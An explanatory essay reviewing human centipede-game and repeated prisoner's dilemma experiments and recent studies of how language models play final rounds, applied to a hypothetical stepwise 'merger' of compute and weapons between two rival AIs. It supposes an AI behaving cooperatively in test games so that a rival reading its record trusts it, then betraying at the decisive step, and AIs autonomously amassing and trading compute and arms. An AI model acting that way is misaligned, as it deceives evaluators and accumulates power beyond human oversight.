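McKelvey and Palfrey explained the results by supposing that players saw a small chance of facing an altruist who always passes. In a simplified version, only the second player might be an altruist. At move 3 the first player can take $1.60. Passing earns the first player $6.40 against an altruist and 80 cents against a selfish player, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an altruist is at least one in seven.

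Suppose the chance of facing an altruist is 5 per cent at the start. Selfish players then imitate altruists only sometimes, as in the mixed equilibrium of Kydd's game. Selfish second players pass at move 2 about 32 per cent of the time, so the chance that a second player who passes is an altruist rises to exactly one in seven. The first player then passes at move 3 one time in seven, which makes a selfish second player indifferent between taking and passing at move 2. Nobody takes at move 1, about 65 per cent of second players take at move 2, and about 86 per cent of players take at each later move. McKelvey and Palfrey likewise found that taking became more common as the pots grew. Their full model, which also allowed for random mistakes, fitted the games well.

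Altruism was not the whole explanation. In a second set of experiments, reported in *An Experimental Study of Constant-sum Centipede Games*, Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey kept the total fixed. The two pots began equal, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger one. Selfish players and altruists should both stop immediately, since waiting creates no extra money and the first split is the fairest. More than half of the games still went past the first move, according to *Engineering & Science*, though all of them ended early.

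The three researchers then proposed that people make mistakes, that they make them less often when they would lose more by it, and that they know others do the same. A player may then pass in the hope that the other player is careless. This model fitted both sets of experiments without assuming any altruists. It is less encouraging for a merger than the altruist model, because two careful AIs might make few mistakes and expect few from each other. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the original design and found somewhat faster unravelling.

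### Learning when to stop

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, unlike the centipede game, players can go back to cooperating after a betrayal. Early experiments on this game seemed to contradict one another. Selten and Stoecker reported in 1986 that players defected earlier as they gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller found in 1993 that they defected later.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the raw data from five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran their own at New York University. The students there played 20 or 30 games, each with a new partner and a known length of four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation earned each player 51 points per round and mutual defection 39. When only one player defected, the defector got 63 points and the cooperator 22 in the easy version, compared with 87 and 5 in the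 difficult version.

To compare these games, Embrey and colleagues calculated how much trust a player needs in order to begin cooperating. They considered only two strategies: always defecting, and cooperating until the other player defects. Let H be the number of rounds, and measure payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. A lone defector then gets 1 + g and a lone cooperator loses ℓ. If p is the probability that the other player is a conditional cooperator, the two strategies are equally good when

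pH − (1 − p)ℓ = p(1 + g)

which gives

p = ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g)

A low value of p means that even a suspicious player has reason to try cooperating.

| Game | Trust needed to begin | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
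| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The two middle rows show no significant difference in first-round cooperation between the difficult game with eight rounds and the easy game with four. Many researchers had supposed that people cooperate more in long games because they find it hard to reason backward through so many rounds, as the unravelling argument requires. If so, the eight-round game should have produced more first-round cooperation. Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from it, while a conditional cooperator can still be exploited only once.

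In the merger, g and ℓ are both 0.5, so the trust needed to begin is 0.5/(H − 1). That is 50 per cent with two steps, about 5.6 per cent with ten and 0.5 per cent with a hundred. If AIs behaved like these students, dividing the merger into many steps would make them much more willing to start. But the calculation leaves out partners who cooperate at first and plan to defect near the end, as most of the students learned to do.

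Players settled on *threshold strategies*, in which a player cooperates until a chosen round, as long as the other does too, and then defects for the rest of the game. In the new experiment, 60 per cent of play fitted such a strategy in the first game and 85 per cent in the last. The threshold moves earlier as players gain experience, because each does best by defecting one round before the other.

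This explains the conflicting results. Beginners often defected early, then tried to return to cooperation. As they learned to cooperate until a threshold round, first defections came later on average, even though the thresholds were moving earlier. Among pairs that got past the first round of the easy eight-round game without a defection, the most common round for the first defection came about one round earlier for every ten games played.

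A and B have already agreed to stop delivering after any betrayal, so they would start with the kind of strategy that students took many games to learn. The early rise in cooperation would not occur, and more experience could only move their thresholds earlier.

Whether small steps protect most of the merger depends on how the threshold changes with the length of the game. The reputation models predict that defection starts a fixed number of steps before the end, so smaller steps would expose less compute. Results from the easy game fit this prediction fairly well. In games 16 to 30, the first defection came with an average of 3.3 rounds left in four-round games and 3.7 in eight-round games, counting the round of the defection. In the difficult game, the averages were 3.7 and 5.9. Two lengths are too few to establish how the threshold changes, especially since the averages include pairs that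 never cooperated.

Embrey and colleagues also fitted a learning model to each student and simulated many more games than a laboratory session allows. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation was still declining after 1,000 games, but so slowly that first-round cooperation could stay above 80 per cent for a long time. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10 per cent. When they switched the simulated students from the easy eight-round game to the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10 per cent in fewer than 50 games. How long cooperation lasted therefore depended more on the payoffs than on who was playing.

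### Players who never defect first

A session of 30 games is too short to show where the decline stops. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, kept the same people playing for 20 weekdays in August 2015. They recruited 113 people through Amazon's online labour market, Mechanical Turk, and 94 completed the experiment. Each day, participants were to play 20 ten-round games with anonymous partners drawn at random. Those who finished played about 375 games and earned about $107 each, on average. The payoffs favoured cooperation, since by Embrey and colleagues' measure a player needed only 11 per cent trust to start cooperating.

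For about a week, players first defected earlier in the game each day. After day 7, Mao and colleagues detected no further change between successive days. Overall cooperation stayed above 84 per cent throughout.

Mao and colleagues credit this to 36 of the 94 players, whom they call resilient cooperators. In at least 80 per cent of their games from day 7 onward, each of the 36 cooperated until their partner defected. They earned less than the other players on every day after the first. The exit survey supports this classification. In it, 38 players said they had deliberately refused to defect first, and 33 of them were among the 36. Other players had started with similar intentions but gave up after partners repeatedly betrayed them in the last rounds.

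The other players gained from the presence of resilient cooperators because, as in Kreps and colleagues' model, they did better by waiting until near the end to defect. In a simulation where 40 per cent of agents were resilient cooperators, the others most often began defecting at round 9. A selfish B betrays A at the same point in the ten-step merger when A sees a 40 per cent chance that B is a reciprocator. Cooperation in the simulation stayed stable for 4,000 games, but when fewer than about 10 per cent of the agents were resilient, it unravelled back to the first round.

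The simulation assumes that resilient cooperators never change, so it cannot show that real ones would hold out for 4,000 games. Embrey and colleagues also found that removing the most cooperative students from their own simulations sped up the unravelling only a little. Still, the resilient cooperators in Mao and colleagues' experiment did hold out for four weeks at a cost to themselves, which is better evidence than either simulation. How common such people are is less clear. Andreoni and Miller, who had students play 20 ten-round games, estimated that about 20 per cent of players would have to be altruistic to explain their results.

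Some resilient cooperators may have been protecting their future earnings. Each player faced each of the same 50 or so people about seven or eight times, though anonymously, and several said that cooperation was rational in such a long experiment. Others mentioned fairness, guilt or the other player's welfare. A and B would have no later games with each other, so only motives like fairness, guilt or concern for the other's welfare could lead either of them to deliver at the last step.

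### Starting small

In all these prisoner's dilemmas, the stakes were the same in every round. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) asked whether people would cooperate more if a relationship began with small stakes. They studied a prisoner's dilemma played twice and varied how the total stakes were split between the two rounds. In their theory, some people prefer to cooperate if they think the other player is likely enough to cooperate, and people differ in how likely that has to be. The theory implies that, under certain conditions, total earnings are highest when the second round is worth more than the first.

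A small first round lets hesitant people begin with little at risk, and cooperation there can make them confident enough for the larger round. But if the second round is too much larger, selfish players will find it easy to fake cooperation in the first. Yoder and Haynes's test of the reassurance game likewise favoured moderate first-round stakes.

In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019) let players decide how to divide the stakes between the two rounds. The 2016 working paper, *Starting Small*, reports that players found the division that earned them the most, which put the smaller stakes first. Starting small also raised earnings more when players chose it than when the experimenters imposed the same division, perhaps because agreeing on a cautious start made players more confident that their partners meant to cooperate. A and B would also choose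 their own schedule, although a selfish B could accept a cautious one as readily as a trustworthy B could.

Starting small may also help when people mainly need assurance that others will join in. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of setting the stakes for groups. Groups coordinated best at high stakes when the stakes had risen gradually. This supports taking small steps when each agent wants to finish as long as the other does, as in a stag hunt. It is weaker evidence that small steps work between agents who would rather cheat.

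Caution can also reduce what players earn. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) studies relationships with no fixed end, in which a sender decides how much to trust a receiver who may not be trustworthy. An earlier summary, VCEE's *New working paper*, reports strong evidence that senders raise their trust gradually when receivers reciprocate. Yet the two sides sometimes earned less in total than they did when senders could only trust fully or not at all. Kartal and colleagues varied the uncertainty about receivers and the returns to trust, and found that gradual trust could raise or lower total earnings depending on the circumstances.

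The merger shows how this can happen. Suppose payoffs lose 10 per cent of their value with each step of delay. A single handover between honest partners gains each side 50 immediately, while ten equal steps bring gains with a present value of only about 32.6. If B withholds from the start, A loses 25 in the single handover and 2.5 in the gradual one. The single handover is therefore better for A if it thinks the chance that B will deliver throughout is above about 56 per cent. Below that, the protection is worth the delay. (A selfish B that would deliver at first and cheat later makes gradual transfer look better, because by then A has gained something.)

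People who want to cooperate may therefore lose by being too careful with one another. In the merger, this loss depends mostly on how long each delivery takes to check. Two AIs that could check a delivery in a minute would lose little by starting small.

### What carries over to a single merger

If two AIs resemble the people in these experiments, they can expect that a known last step will not by itself stop them from starting to merge. Suppose the merger went like the later games in Mao and colleagues' experiment, where players other than the resilient cooperators first defected at about round 8 on average. If B betrayed A at step 8 of ten, A would end with 132.5 and B with 142.5, both much more than the 100 each would have kept under full unravelling.

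A merger may not closely resemble these games, because it happens only once. People started their first game without having seen how such games end, and some learned to defect earlier only after days of losses. If A and B are just as inexperienced, the high cooperation in early games is the better guide. But an AI could rehearse the merger thousands of times against copies of itself or models of its rival before the first delivery. It would then have more experience than any human subject, and the long-run simulations would be more relevant than the first session.

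The size of the payoffs is a smaller worry than it may seem, at least for the early steps. McKelvey and Palfrey's players stopped at the first move more often when the payoffs were higher, but 85 per cent of the high-payoff games still continued past that move.

A more serious difference is that none of these experiments includes a last step at which the victim loses everything, as A would if it gave up its weapons and B did not. In the four-move centipede game, a first player who passes every time and is betrayed at the last move still gets 80 cents, twice what they would have got by ending the game on the first move. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players keep what they earned in earlier rounds.

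A would also learn less from B's cooperation up to that point than the players in Mao and colleagues' games learned from their partners'. In those games the last round was worth no more than the others, so many selfish players defected at round 8 or 9, and a partner who was still cooperating after round 9 was more likely than average to be a resilient cooperator. When the last step is large, a selfish B has strong reason to keep cooperating until then. Even if resilient cooperators were as common among AIs as among those players, A would face a 60 per cent chance of betrayal when it disarmed, far above the roughly 8 per cent it could accept in the earlier example.

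## What do current AI models do when they know the end is coming?

Some current AI models cooperate through the second-to-last round and defect in the last, some are about as cooperative in the last round as in the one before, and a few hardly cooperate at all. These are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An experimenter describes a game in words, lists what happened in earlier rounds and asks the model for its next move.

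An experiment tests unravelling only if the models are told when the game will end. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treated its models' steady cooperation, which averaged 89 to 95 per cent through round 15, as a departure from backward induction. According to a later correction, the models were never told which round was the last, and a player who doesn't know that can have good reason to keep cooperating.

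Older models that knew the length of the game tended to stop cooperating near the end. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model play ten rounds in which each could pay into a shared pot. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large contributed roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the time at first, but their contributions collapsed in the final rounds.

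### Three ways to play the last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. In the ten-round games, the prompt gave the total number of rounds and the current round number. The two choices had neutral labels such as J and F. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing.

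The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

| Model (developer) | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 70.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 69.0% |
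| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The two Claude Opus models still cooperated in more than half of the final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54 per cent through round 9, then fell to zero in round 10. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, cooperated at most 2.7 per cent of the time in any round.

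These figures pool all the ten-round cooperation games, including public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas. Apart from GPT-5 Nano, the models in the table played only against simple programs, such as tit-for-tat or one that always defects, with one trial for each combination. The supplement gives inconsistent sample sizes, but the percentages fit Claude Opus 4.6 cooperating in the final round of 41 out of 72 games and Gemini 3 Pro in none out of 61.

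The choice of opponents makes the level of cooperation hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its partner defected, so many of its final-round defections may have been retaliation against programs that had already defected. The change in cooperation from round 9 to round 10 is more informative, and for this model it was close to zero.

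It is unclear why Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates at the end. Its written explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the final round, and Affonso suggests that training may have made the model value cooperation for its own sake. But he accepts that such models may not be inclined to apply backward induction here, and his experiment cannot distinguish between the two possibilities. The difference would matter in a merger, since if B delivers only because it has not noticed that it could cheat safely, it may notice when more is at stake.

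Gemini 3 models often wrote about trust and reputation through round 9, then about strategy and defection in round 10. Affonso compares this to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues and concludes that these models have learned the logic of games with a known end.

The pattern is also consistent with much simpler reasoning. Against tit-for-tat, a player earns 32 points by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, but only 30 by cooperating throughout or by defecting from round 9 onward. A model can therefore get the best score just by noticing that nobody can respond to its last move, without reasoning backward to round 9.

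### New versions, new endings

A model's successor may play quite differently. Across all the cooperation games, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5 per cent (GPT-5 Nano) among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3 per cent (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 56.8 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash) among Google's Flash models.

Neither company shows a steady trend once its other models are included. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, about as often as GPT-4o Mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7 per cent of the time, well below Gemini 3 Pro's 56.2 per cent. The larger models had one trial per combination, so small differences between them mean little.

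Models with similar average cooperation rates can behave very differently in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated about equally often, both overall and in round 9, but in round 10 version 4.5 cooperated 32.2 per cent of the time and version 4.6 did so 58.9 per cent of the time. Their first nine rounds gave little reason to expect this difference.

### Two endings for the centipede game

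Saponara and colleagues compared eight models with people who had played one of two versions of their six-turn centipede game. In the first version, played by 164 people, a final pass leaves both players with nothing. In the second, played by 162 people, a final pass splits the pot equally.

The chance of an equal split led people to look beyond their own immediate gain. Most of the models behaved almost the same whether the game ended in an equal split or in nothing. This agrees with backward induction, which has the same solution in both versions, but it made the models poor imitations of people. Their probabilities of taking differed from people's by an average of 32 percentage points when the game ended in nothing and 46 when it ended in a split.

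GPT-5.1 was the clearest exception. In the version with the equal split ahead, it passed at every turn, including the last, where B gives up 60 by passing. In the other version, its likelihood of taking rose sharply only in the second half of the game. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took with near certainty from turn 3 on in both versions. Saponara and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have corrected the earlier model's sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear, but they did not test this.

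The researchers asked each model what it would do at every turn and recorded the probability it gave to the answer "take". No model played against an opponent. The researchers also ran the models without reasoning, so none could work through the game before answering. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 might stop earlier or later.

Some models took early without understanding the game. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took almost every time at most turns, which is the right move by backward induction. But GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B passed the comprehension test less than 23 per cent of the time, while most of the eight models passed it more than 97 per cent of the time. Taking early is therefore not enough to show that a model has solved the game.

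Saponara and colleagues also moved the stopping point by changing the prompt. They told each model how much weight to give another player's gains, using values measured in the human samples. Models generally became less likely to take as this weight increased, except on turn 6 of the version that ends in nothing, where passing would hurt both players.

In a standard test of the models' own weights, the results depended on the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. So it is doubtful that these models have stable social preferences, even though they can act out the preferences a prompt describes.

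### A last payment that was worth making

The last step of a merger is safer when each side gains more by finishing than by cheating. But a model may still fail to finish, as one did in an experiment in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026). Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to build a common pool of 120 units. An equal share is 2 units per round, but each player can contribute 0, 2 or 4. If the group misses the target, a catastrophe wipes out whatever the players have kept with probability p.

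Suppose everybody has paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds. The pool then holds 108, and each player has 22 left. If the other five pay again, a player that also pays keeps 20 for certain. A player that withholds keeps 22 with probability 1 − p. Paying is better when

20 > 22(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The lowest risk above zero in the experiment was 10 per cent, so the last payment was worth making at every positive level of risk if the others paid too. At a risk of 90 per cent, a player expects 20 from paying and only 2.2 from withholding.

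Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, usually contributed for nine rounds and then contributed nothing in the tenth. Groups of six copies reached the target in 2 per cent of games. Every group would have reached it if each copy had repeated its previous move.

Huynh and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-235B was responding to the round number and not to the state of the pool. The model also stopped paying in the last round when it played with five programs that had paid 2 units in every round, and those groups missed the target in almost every game by that single payment. It skipped the last round just as often when the other players' equal shares would have been enough without it. These results make it less likely that each copy stopped because it expected the others to stop.

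A single player of this kind could make the whole group miss its target. Six copies of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 could cover the missing payment because they had already paid more than their equal share.

A reward for finishing protects the last step only if both A and B take it into account. If B withholds out of habit at the end of a sequence, it will do so even when it loses by it. A merger whose whole reward depends on the last few units would suffer more from this habit than one that allowed a small shortfall. But a fixed allowance would also let a selfish agent safely keep that many units.

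How often Qwen3-235B stopped in the last round also varied widely with the wording of the prompt. When the researchers deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, the model paid almost twice as much in total and reached the target.

The models that paid reliably did not always show good judgement. Four of the five paid about the same amount at every risk level above zero, and four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying could only lose them money. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped paying at zero risk once the prompt said that only their own final payoff mattered. Their earlier payments may have been a default response to a request that sounded like a shared project.

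GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's model in the experiment, was more selective about when it paid. It paid nothing when the risk was zero, and it skipped the last round mostly when the group no longer needed its payment.

### The same game with larger numbers

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number should not change how a rational player behaves. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 10,000 prisoner's dilemma games, each with an announced length of ten rounds. Five models played against copies of themselves, with the standard payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The payoffs were penalties in a story about a criminal interrogation, and the prompt told each model that it was either cooperative or selfish.

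Every model's behaviour changed with the scale of the numbers. xAI's Grok 4.20 cooperated between 27 and 91 per cent of the time, depending on the scale, while Claude Haiku 4.5 varied only between 37 and 45 per cent. The models often changed in opposite directions, and the largest shifts came at the low end of the scale. When no number was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. Han and colleagues list several possible causes, such as the way models represent fractions, but could not separate their effects.

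The experiment shows that a model's cooperation record may depend on the units in the prompt. In the merger, one unit is 1,000 processors, so the same delivery can be described as 10 units or 10,000 processors. If B were one of these models, it might behave differently under the two descriptions. The experiment does not show what models would do if more were really at stake, because a penalty of 10,000 has no more real effect on a language model than a penalty of 0.1.

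Merging in small steps also relies on each side reacting to what the other has just done. Han and colleagues found that in all five models, the next move depended more on the model's own previous move than on its partner's. Four of the models still tended to reward cooperation, but Qwen3-235B was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had done so. If B behaved like that, A's threat to stop delivering would do little to keep B cooperating. Affonso's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest a much stronger response to the partner, so not all models share this weakness.

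### What a rival could learn from the record

Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B plays like Claude Opus 4.6 and a 50 per cent chance that it plays like Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 55.6 per cent of its ninth rounds and Gemini 3 Pro in 54.1 per cent. If A sees B cooperate in round 9, its estimate that B plays like Claude Opus 4.6 rises to only about 51 per cent. Yet one of the models cooperated in most of its final rounds and the other in none.

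If the last step were 10 units of compute, A would lose only 2.5 through this ignorance. But if the last step is disarmament, A could lose everything, and even the agent with a strong dislike of betrayal needed to be about 92 per cent sure that its rival would cooperate. The closest figure in these experiments is Claude Opus 4.6's 92.8 per cent cooperation rate after a partner had cooperated, but that figure combines rounds 2 to 10, and the rate in the last round alone could be lower.

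The final rounds of earlier games are better evidence, because Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 differ sharply there. But if B knows that A will read its record before deciding whether to merge, B's choice in the final round of a test game still affects whether A trusts it. A selfish B would then cooperate throughout the test and betray A in the merger. Gemini 3 Pro showed no sign of such planning, since it defected openly in every final round.

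The record may also belong to an earlier version of B. With month-long audits, the halving schedule takes about seven months, longer than the gap between the releases of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. If B were updated as OpenAI's models were, A could begin the merger with a cooperative partner and finish it with one that takes at the first good opportunity.

None of these experiments includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5; the newest model tested is GPT-5.6 Luna. Changes between earlier versions went in both directions, so they give no basis for guessing how the newer models would play a last round.

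Two AIs that were really merging would also have something to lose, unlike all of these models, which owned no compute and started each game no worse off for a bad result in the last one. An agent with stable goals and 100 units at stake would have good reason to study the last step carefully, and changes in the agreement's wording should affect it much less. That would remove some of the erratic behaviour in these games, such as Qwen3-235B's refusal to make a payment that benefited it, but also any cooperation that exists only because a model has not worked out that it could gain by defecting.
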